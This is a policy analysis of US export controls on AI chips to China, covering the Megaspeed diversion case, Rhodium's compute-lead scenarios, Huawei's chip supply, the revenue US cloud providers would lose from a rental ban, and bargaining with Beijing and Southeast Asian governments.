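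Megaspeed shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. The Singapore-based company bought Nvidia chips, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented computing power to Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US authorities suspect it also sent some chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

The suspicion arises partly because Nvidia had not accounted for all of Megaspeed's chips. By November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had catalogued servers for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

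| Statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 50,000 chips were unaccounted for | Press reporting |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Allegation under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Megaspeed poses a "significant risk" of diversion | Formal finding by BIS |
| Megaspeed committed a crime | No court has found this, and no charges had been reported by 24 November |

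The larger sums in the press need similar care. Rogelberg mentions suspicions about at least $7.5 billion worth of chips, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Chips in a deal may not have been delivered, and even delivery doesn't prove that they went to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The listing came some 17 months later. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) emphasises that even then BIS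 cited a risk and did not say that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed had said that it complied with all American and local laws on shipments, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

During those 17 months, other suppliers could deal with Megaspeed unless another rule stopped them, because it had not been listed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Pete Ricketts complained about the delay, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reported. The research firm Rhodium Group cites press reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's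 influence.

Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore is also among the seven companies that BIS listed. BIS named no parent company in its listing, but CNBC identified Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will pursue all legal avenues.

The case is a reason to be pessimistic about leakage overseas. Investigators knew of a suspicious company, had its supplier's cooperation and visited it with local police, but still took more than a year to restrict its purchases. Chips in Virginia are easier to inspect and don't have to pass through a foreign port. That is an argument for letting Chinese customers rent in the United States if they are going to rent anywhere.

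### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note published on 2 December 2026, compares such a policy with strict enforcement. It measures the American lead as the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

In one of Rhodium's scenarios, President Trump strikes a deal with Beijing that channels China's remote access through the largest US cloud providers. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw licences for the H200. That would reverse the case-by-case policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless the "back doors" of smuggling and unregulated rentals are closed. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending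 on how many AI chips China makes.

| American lead | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few chips | 2030, if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, instead of 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The lead of 17 looks dramatic partly because a ratio rises steeply when the smaller stock shrinks. Dividing 1 by each lead gives Chinese computing power as a share of the American stock. If China makes few chips, its share in 2030 is 20% with rentals and 6% under strict enforcement. If it makes many, the shares are 33% and 20%. In either case, strict enforcement reduces Chinese computing power by about 13 or 14% of the American stock, assuming that stock is the same with rentals as under strict enforcement. Whether China makes few or many chips changes its share by about the same amount.

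Rhodium thinks a muddled policy is more likely than either scenario. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House to keep the government from committing to either one.

### How much of the effect comes from rentals?

Rhodium's headline figures for strict enforcement combine three measures, so a ban on rentals alone cannot take credit for the whole rise from 6 to 12. ChinaTalk's estimate of where China gets its computing power allows a rough division. In spring 2026, rentals supplied 36% of the total and smuggled chips 16%. If the proportions were the same in 2027 and the American stock did not change, a lead of 6 would become:

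| What China loses | American lead |
|---|---|
| Rentals in US data centres only | 6.3 times |
| All smuggled chips | 7.1 times |
| All rentals | 9.4 times |
| All rentals and all smuggled chips | 12.5 times |

The last figure is close to Rhodium's 12, although the two calculations are unrelated. On these numbers, rentals account for about 70% of the computing power China would lose, or about 60% with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. The true share could be larger, because better enforcement cannot retrieve chips already in China.

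It could also be smaller if H200 sales would otherwise have grown. Licensed sales were at a standstill in late 2026, but they can have a large effect. IFP, a think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. If Washington instead approved exports of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below 4. These figures cover new computing power and Rhodium's cover the total installed, so they are not directly comparable, but they do show that a decision about chip sales can have a larger effect than one about rentals.

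The effect of closing US data centres to Chinese customers depends on how much demand would move there from other routes. In the table above, closing them alone raises the lead by only 0.3. If strict enforcement closed every other route and none of the overseas customers moved to US data centres, the lead would be 11.4 instead of 12.5. If those customers replaced half of their overseas chips in the United States, it would drop to about 9. The actual American lead would be smaller still, because Rhodium counts a chip in Virginia as part of the American stock even while ByteDance is using it.

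## Would a ban push customers to Chinese chips?

A ban would shift some spending to Chinese chips, but few extra chips would be sold in the next few years because Chinese factories cannot meet current demand. Beijing already presses its companies to buy domestic chips, so much of the shift would happen without a ban. The ban's effect could be larger over five to ten years. American cloud companies would probably lose $1 billion to $2.5 billion in yearly revenue at first, but could earn most of it back by renting the same chips to other customers.

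### The case for keeping Chinese customers

Rhodium Group summarises the view of Jensen Huang and his allies: tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance, and would waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American computing power. Applied to rentals, the argument runs like this:

1. A Chinese company loses the Nvidia chips it rents and spends the money on Chinese ones.
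2. Chinese chipmakers use the revenue to expand and to design better chips. Their new customers help by finding faults and writing software.
3. The chips become good and plentiful enough to sell abroad, along with Chinese cloud services that run on them.
4. American companies lose revenue that would have paid for research.

Software is one reason to take the American industry's warning seriously. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a team that rents Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Virginia can keep using it. A team that has to move to Huawei's chips must rewrite and retest much of its code, and then has less reason to return to Nvidia. People outside the American industry make similar predictions. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that the November 2026 rule cuts China's access to chips in the short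 term and gives Beijing another incentive to develop its own.

### What Chinese companies did after the November rule

Within two weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began redirecting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on four unnamed sources. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips, but may now give domestic suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance on chips of its own design as well as Huawei's and Cambricon's. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle on an amount.

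This is the best direct evidence for the substitution argument, but it also shows that substitution is incomplete. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Z.AI, a Chinese start-up, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that without overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. These delays suggest that the companies could not simply switch to Huawei chips.

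Tencent and Alibaba were giving bad news to their own shareholders and had no obvious reason to invent it, although Chinese companies might exaggerate the damage to make the rule look harsh. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China". On the same call, he said that in the longer run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

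The big Chinese clouds might still gain customers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who said that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed to secure scarce computing power in China because they invested early in data centres there. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. That would strengthen the big clouds against other Chinese companies, but it would not give them more chips to compete abroad.

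### How good are the chips?

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Huawei sells it in two versions with different memory. Its published specifications compare with Nvidia's as follows:

| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1,600 |
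| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 8,000 |

The 950DT matches the H20 on bandwidth and has more than three times its computing power, so on paper it is a good replacement for the chips Chinese companies now use to run finished models. It is a much poorer replacement for the Blackwells they rent for training, because a developer would need four to five 950DTs in place of each B200.

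Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. It will soon be able to link up to 100,000 in one cluster, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950s would have the computing power of 50,000 H100s. If it ran as efficiently as a well-managed Nvidia cluster, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. So Chinese chips could train a frontier model, though they would need more electricity and engineering than Nvidia chips. The leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips.

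Huawei will not close the gap with Nvidia soon. It plans to double the computing power of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. The 970 would then have about as much computing power as two H100s, slightly less than the B200, which Nvidia was already selling in early 2025. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to trail by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei may beat its own timetable, though. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has moved the training version of the 960 forward by nine months.

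### How many can China make?

The limited supply of Chinese chips is a bigger obstacle than their quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure on assumptions that favour Huawei: 800,000 AI chips made in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would then produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

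The same assumption shows what replacing the rentals would take:

2,000,000 chips × 0.5 = 1,000,000 H100-equivalents

By a generous estimate, a year of Huawei's chip production would provide about as much computing power as Chinese companies rent worldwide. Using it all to replace the rentals would leave nothing for the customers who buy the chips today. Replacing only the rentals in US data centres, about 150,000 H100-equivalents, would take 300,000 Huawei chips, or 15% of the year's output. That is more manageable, but those chips also have buyers. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia.

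Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a tight supply of components. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. When factories are this full, another customer mostly drives up the price. ByteDance might outbid a Chinese bank for 10,000 Ascend chips, but the bank would then go without them, and China's total computing power would not increase. Huawei would earn more profit, which matters later.

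Several things limit production:

- **Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI considers it Huawei's main bottleneck. US export controls have cut China off from the latest HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and Huawei's older Ascend 910C needs eight stacks per chip.
- **Manufacturing.** SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, its Taiwanese competitor. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from raw wafer to finished processor, compared with three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.
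- **Competition for wafers.** Cambricon, Huawei's smaller rival, hopes to make half a million chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that it needs the same SMIC production lines as Huawei, which also uses them for phone processors.
- **The November rule itself.** BIS also made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering them towards much older processes, AsiaOne reports.

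A single BIS rule increased demand for Chinese chips and reduced their supply. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* cites industry insiders who said the supply of AI chips in China could suffer in the short term, depending on enforcement and on how much domestic factories can make.

Some forecasters are more optimistic about China. SemiAnalysis' September 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC would soon have enough advanced capacity for the Ascend, rising to 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. SMIC's 98% figure does not refute this, because the company also makes many simpler chips. On memory, Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind, with the Chinese manufacturer CXMT shipping the kind of HBM in 2026 that SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Futurum describes how advanced the memory is,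 while Epoch AI describes how much of it China can make, so both may be right.

The most bullish forecast is from Bernstein Research. According to Forkast, it expects domestic chips to supply 55% of the Chinese market by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and domestic capacity to exceed demand in 2028. Part of that rise would happen even if Huawei didn't increase its output, because the domestic share goes up when foreign chips leave the market. Chinese chipmakers could also meet domestic demand without matching Nvidia's worldwide output. Still, a surplus in 2028 looks optimistic given the year-long waits for chips in late 2026.

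### Beijing's own pressure

The substitution argument depends on Chinese companies staying with American chips if Washington lets them, but Beijing has been working against that. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from early November that Chinese authorities had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. Those chips have four times the computing power that Chinese companies are thought to rent inside the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes Chinese policies that steadily push out foreign suppliers in favour of local ones. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst's estimate that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, but in May 2026 Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei.

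Domestic chips also gained ground while overseas rentals were legal and growing. Bernstein's 17% figure is from 2023, and Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Access to rented Blackwells evidently did not stop China from building its own chip industry.

Rentals may even have helped Beijing protect its chipmakers. A government that blocks imported chips to protect its own manufacturers normally hurts every company that needs good chips. Beijing could avoid much of that harm as long as ByteDance and Alibaba could train their models in Malaysia, because it could reserve the home market for Huawei without making its best AI developers depend on Huawei. Tan similarly argues that remote access to frontier chips is one reason Beijing feels less dependent on buying American ones. On this view, ending the rentals would make protecting Huawei more harmful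 to China's AI developers. Beijing might respond by letting in more H200s, or it might accept slower AI development and keep restricting imports. Nobody knows yet which it would do, because Nvidia's shipments to China are frozen.

### The next five to ten years

Over time, the extra money could matter more. Huawei can build factories, CXMT can produce more HBM, and SMIC's engineers can learn to get more working chips from each wafer as they make more wafers. Software also improves with use, because developers who have to train on Ascends find the bugs and write the missing tools, which helps later users. This is the most persuasive part of the substitution argument, because state money cannot easily replace demanding customers.

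A ban would shift at most about $1.6 billion a year to Huawei, which is what Chinese companies now spend on rentals in US data centres at the price calculated below. That is 13% of the $12 billion that Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026, and the real figure would be lower because rental fees also pay for buildings and electricity. The roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent overseas would be worth about $10.7 billion at the same price, nearly as much as Huawei's entire expected AI chip revenue. Most of the push towards Chinese chips therefore already comes from the November rule, provided that BIS enforces it.

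The ban's share would be larger if customers turned away from Malaysia would otherwise have rented chips in Virginia. In that case the ban would deny them many more chips and leave them with more money to spend in China. This benefit and drawback grow together, so it makes little sense to argue both that a ban would hardly affect China's AI developers and that it would transform the country's chip industry.

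More revenue does not remove every obstacle for Chinese chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's difficulties to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept the company at an older manufacturing process. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that China's largest state chip fund already has close to $100 billion. Extra revenue helps a chipmaker less when it is short of machines and memory than when it is short of money.

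The United States has the same fivefold lead in two of Rhodium's four outcomes for 2030. One combines rentals through US providers with a weak Chinese chip industry, and the other combines strict enforcement with a strong one. So even if strict controls were the only reason the Chinese industry succeeded, the United States would be no worse off in 2030 than if it had allowed rentals, and it would have had a larger lead in the meantime. If the controls were only part of the reason, it would be better off on average.

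This test's weakness is that it stops in 2030. China would be in a stronger position in 2035 with a large chip industry of its own than if it still rented from Oracle, and later controls on rentals wouldn't affect that industry. Substitution is a small concern if the important years for AI are the next three or four, and a larger one if the contest lasts decades. Even then, Beijing's determination to build the industry probably matters more than whether Chinese companies can rent chips in US data centers.

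### Would operators abroad choose Chinese chips?

Tan describes a related worry that data centre companies in Southeast Asia and elsewhere may buy Chinese chips to avoid the cost of investigating every customer, if American chips come with that duty. Southeast Asia's market for space in shared data centres is expected to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so a shift there could spread Chinese technical standards along with the hardware. Egan warns more generally that relying too much on restrictions can alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

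The evidence that operators are switching is thin. Bloomberg has reported that Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to The Straits Times, but this does not show that operators there are installing its chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. By early December 2026 no large foreign operator was publicly known to have replaced Nvidia chips with Chinese ones because of the November rule. Nanos and colleagues write that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, but those operators may be leaving the business rather than switching to Chinese chips.

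It hasn't happened, for good reasons. Chinese chips are so scarce at home that Huawei would have to take any exports from domestic customers. It might do that for a few thousand chips, since Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, but it is unlikely to do so for hundreds of thousands. An operator that bought Huawei's Ascend chips to escape US rules would also take on a different US legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology and without a licence.

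ByteDance rents in Johor because it can use Nvidia's Blackwell chips there, which it can't import into China. If the data centers there used Huawei's Ascend chips instead, ByteDance would lose its main reason to rent in Johor, since it could run the same chips in Inner Mongolia. An operator that switched to Ascends would therefore need Malaysian or Indonesian customers willing to use them. Some may be, especially for running Chinese open-weight models, which developers can adapt to Huawei's hardware.

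More importantly, this objection barely applies to a ban on US providers. Such a ban would give a Malaysian company no new duties and, if anything, would leave it with fewer American competitors for Chinese tenants. The compliance costs that Tan describes come from rules on foreign operators, such as the November rule and the controls that BIS could write under the Remote Access Security Act. Those costs are a reason to keep such rules simple, but they have little bearing on whether Oracle should serve ByteDance.

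### What would US cloud companies lose?

The Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate of ByteDance's American rentals, 60,000 Blackwells with a range of 10,000 to 200,000, gives the number of chips. The best available price is Tencent's deal in Japan, at $80,000 per B200. Its hourly equivalent depends on how long the contract lasts. Over three years it would be:

$80,000 ÷ (3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.04 per chip-hour

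60,000 chips × $3.04 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.6 billion a year

If the contract were shorter, the hourly price would be higher. The table shows yearly revenue for different contract lengths and numbers of chips:

| Price per chip-hour | 10,000 chips | 60,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.83 (five-year contract) | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $3.04 (three-year contract) | $0.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
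| $4.57 (two-year contract) | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $8.0 billion |

Uncertainty about the number of chips affects the answer much more than uncertainty about the price. SemiAnalysis's higher projection of Chinese spending, $20 billion on three-year rentals, would be $6.7 billion a year, which suggests the right-hand column is closer. The table also leaves out American providers' sites abroad, especially Oracle's cluster in Johor, and any American rentals by companies other than ByteDance.

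These sums are small for the industry as a whole. Amazon's cloud business took in about $108 billion in 2024 and Google's about $43 billion, and Microsoft reported more than $75 billion for Azure in the year to June 2025. The central estimate of $1.6 billion is 0.7% of their combined revenue, and the highest figure in the table is 3.5%. All three businesses have grown since, so the current shares are lower. The loss could be serious for a single company. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business took in only about $10 billion in the year to May 2025, and ByteDance is one of its largest customers.

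A provider that lost its Chinese customers would also keep the chips, and could recover some of the lost revenue by renting them to others. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it expected to be short of capacity until at least the following summer, and American AI developers have since reserved much of the newest hardware. ByteDance's 150,000 H100-equivalents are under 2% of the nine million or so that cloud companies worldwide could rent out, too few to lower prices much even if they all came onto the market. If a provider needed three months to find new customers and had to charge them 10% less, it would lose about a third of the first year's revenue, or $520 million on the central estimate, and $160 million a year after that.

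This also weakens the claim that a ban would deprive American research of funding. Nvidia has already sold the chips to the provider, and a new tenant creates the same demand for the next generation of chips as ByteDance did. The claim would be stronger if demand for AI computing fell, because a provider that had borrowed to build a cluster for ByteDance could then be left with idle chips and debt.

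Providers would also give up potential new business. If Chinese companies moved half of their overseas rentals to the United States, they would rent another 200,000 Blackwells there, worth about $5.3 billion a year at the three-year price. That is more than three times the central estimate of what American data centres earn from them now. But providers that are short of chips could serve this new demand only by turning other customers away or building more data centres, so in the near term much of the revenue would replace revenue from other customers.

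## Would a ban strengthen or weaken the US in bargaining with Beijing?

A ban confined to data centres in the United States would probably add little to American bargaining power, because the rentals it would end supply only about 5% of China's computing power. The November 2026 rule has already used up much of the leverage that cloud access gave Washington. Legal authority to impose a ban may be more useful in negotiations than the ban itself, since Washington could offer not to use it. China could retaliate against either the authority or the ban, most painfully by restricting exports of rare earths.

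### Two arguments about leverage

In May 2026, Tan made two opposing arguments. The first is for waiting to cut off cloud access. If China's AI development became more threatening, the US could reduce China's computing power very quickly by cutting off that access. But it can "pull this lever only once". Cutting off access early would give up that option for a small immediate gain, because Chinese companies will find other ways to get computing power.

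The second argument is for imposing a ban now. Washington can offer Beijing licences for chips slightly better than China's own, such as the H200, and ask for concessions in return. That offer is worth little while Chinese companies can rent much better chips in Malaysia or Virginia. If the United States blocked the rentals, Beijing would probably concede more to get the licences.

Both arguments assume that hurting Chinese companies also influences the Chinese government. ByteDance might give up a great deal to keep its American clusters, but it is Beijing that negotiates with Washington, and Beijing has been pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips anyway. American leverage is therefore smaller than the companies' demand for chips suggests.

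### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

The best evidence of how this bargaining works comes from a dispute over a different export control. In September 2025, BIS published its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. Within two weeks, China announced sweeping export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, aircraft and missiles. Tan notes that heavy American tariffs also contributed to China's decision. He adds that China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defence industry depends. In November, both sides suspended their measures in a one-year truce.

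Tan counts this as a use of American leverage because Washington secured access to rare earths partly by suspending its new rule. But Beijing had restricted rare earths partly because of that rule. Washington gave up a new control to regain access it had before, and Beijing learned that threatening the supply of magnets could stop an American export control within weeks.

The truce now runs only until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until then. China extended its own measures on the same day, 9 November, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). These were its export waivers for certain critical minerals and its suspension of a 24% tariff, special port fees and measures against 27 American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had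 said in September that a two-month extension would give both sides more time to work on economic issues.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to maintain the truce, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Both accounts can be right if the leaders promised to continue the truce without settling its terms. The suspensions the two governments announced in November still end on 10 January.

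### Can an unused threat be credible?

A government can credibly threaten something it has never done, provided the other side believes it has the power and the will. Credibility also depends on cost, and the threat of a ban looks believable because American providers could rent most of the chips to someone else.

Washington's legal power to stop these rentals is less certain, because a rental inside the United States involves no export for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control. If Washington threatened today to cut off ByteDance's access to chips in Virginia, Beijing could reasonably question whether it had the legal authority to do so.

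Washington has been inconsistent about imposing and enforcing export controls. It imposed the November rule a week after extending the truce, just as Trump was leaving for Asia. But it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and it suspended the affiliates rule about six weeks after publishing it. Trump also seemed to sympathise with officials who hold back. ABC News reported that when he was asked about tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments over the delay in restricting Megaspeed, he said, "We're having a very good relationship with China right now", and added that he understood both sides. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that good relations with Washington protect China from some controls.

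The threat would also be weaker if Beijing expected Washington to end the rentals no matter what China did, because Beijing would then have no reason to make concessions to keep them. The threat has to come with a believable promise that cooperation will preserve access. A ban written into law would make that promise hard to give, because the president would need Congress to lift it, whereas BIS can loosen a licensing policy by itself. Tan suggests that the authority in the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) could serve as a lever even if BIS never used it, which would fix the legal weakness and keep the threat available for bargaining.

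Tan's "only once" is too strong if taken literally, because the affiliates rule shows that a government can impose a control, suspend it and keep the option of bringing it back. However, the government cannot repeat the surprise of the first cut-off. A developer that has never lost access may have no other cluster ready, but after losing it once, it will plan for the next cut-off. Chinese companies began moving money to domestic chips within two weeks of the November rule, so a later ban on American rentals would surprise them less.

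### Does dependence make a later cut-off more powerful?

It does if the dependence is large. At present, losing all rentals in US data centres would set back the growth of China's computing power by about three weeks. Suppose instead that Washington left American data centres open and that Chinese companies moved half of their overseas rentals there, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while losing the rest. With the 150,000 they already rent in the United States and the 1.8 million they own, including smuggled chips, the American share would be:

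650,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 27%

If China's computing power kept growing 2.4-fold a year, China would make up that loss in about four months. The best argument for channelling Chinese customers into American data centres, as in the deal between Trump and Beijing that Rhodium Group models, is that it would turn the threat of a ban from a minor one into a serious one.

While the US held a ban in reserve, though, Chinese developers would use the chips and keep every model they trained. American companies would also come to depend on the rental business. A provider that had borrowed billions to build clusters for ByteDance would lobby against closing them, and the larger the business grew, the harder it would be for a president to carry out the threat.

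A cut-off in a crisis would also achieve less than those who favor waiting hope. If China blockaded Taiwan, the Chinese army would still have the models on its own machines, so the cut-off would work more like an economic sanction than like disabling a weapon.

The case for Washington to wait depends more on how fast AI develops than on any theory of bargaining. Rhodium Group traces the disagreement over timing to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Many supporters of tight controls think that models may soon be able to build their successors without human help, giving the leading country a decisive advantage. If so, the US would need to use its lead in computing power before then, and leverage saved for a later crisis may be useless. Jensen Huang and others expect more ordinary progress, in which case the US has less to lose by waiting.

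### Do open rentals weaken other controls?

Beijing's lukewarm response when Washington offered to license the H200 supports the idea that cloud rentals weaken US bargaining power, since Chinese companies would have less need for the chip if they could rent better ones. But Beijing also wanted to protect its own chipmakers, and it might have rejected the H200 even if its companies couldn't rent chips.

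Events since November do not favor either explanation, because Nvidia stopped shipping to China at about the same time that renting chips overseas became harder. If shipments resume and Beijing lets in more H200s than before, that will suggest the rentals had been weakening Washington's offer. If Beijing still keeps them out, the main reason was probably to protect domestic chipmakers.

ByteDance's rentals in US data centres may be enough on their own to weaken the offer of H200 licences. The United States reportedly licensed up to 100,000 H200s for ByteDance, which have the same computing power as that number of H100s. ByteDance rents an estimated 150,000 H100-equivalents in US data centres, and those chips are better than H200s. A ban would therefore make an H200 licence more valuable to ByteDance, but it would raise the value to Moonshot or Tencent much less unless they too moved to American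 data centres.

### How Beijing answered the November rule

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on 17 November. The foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control what people do in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry objected that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

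This was a stronger response than the ministry had given earlier in the year. In May, Washington tightened controls on Chinese companies' overseas units. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that change as closing a related loophole. When a reporter asked in June about Washington's move to close "regulatory loopholes", the commerce ministry told the United States to correct its practices but made no threats, according to *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (Global Times, 2026).

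| American measure | Where it mainly applied | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Exports worldwide | Sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports, later suspended |
| Controls on Chinese companies' overseas units, May 2026 | Third countries | Protest only |
| Telecommunications restrictions on Chinese companies, by August 2026 | United States | Export controls on drones and other countermeasures |
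| November 2026 rule | Third countries | Threat of countermeasures |

Beijing does not appear to have carried out its November threat by early December. That may mean it values the truce more than its companies' access to rented chips, or it may be waiting to see how strictly BIS treats existing data centres, which have until 17 February to obtain licences. Beijing would not need a new countermeasure, because it could let its critical-mineral waivers lapse on 10 January. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, also saw the chip curbs as a test of the truce.

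### The countries that host the data centres

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese demand may now be at risk. The government's first response was to cooperate. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said he would ask Washington how the licences would work, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had seen no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules.

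Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has since been firmer. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about factories, so it is unclear how far he would resist limits on rentals. Five days later he called the US restrictions "quite worrying" and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He was seeking a common position among Southeast Asian governments and had discussed this with Singapore, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

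Singapore has been more accommodating. Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips there and promised to act against those that use Singapore to get round export controls. Wong also thought Singapore could manage any impact from tighter rules, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments then agreed to follow up on ways to keep Singapore's "trusted access" to American technology.

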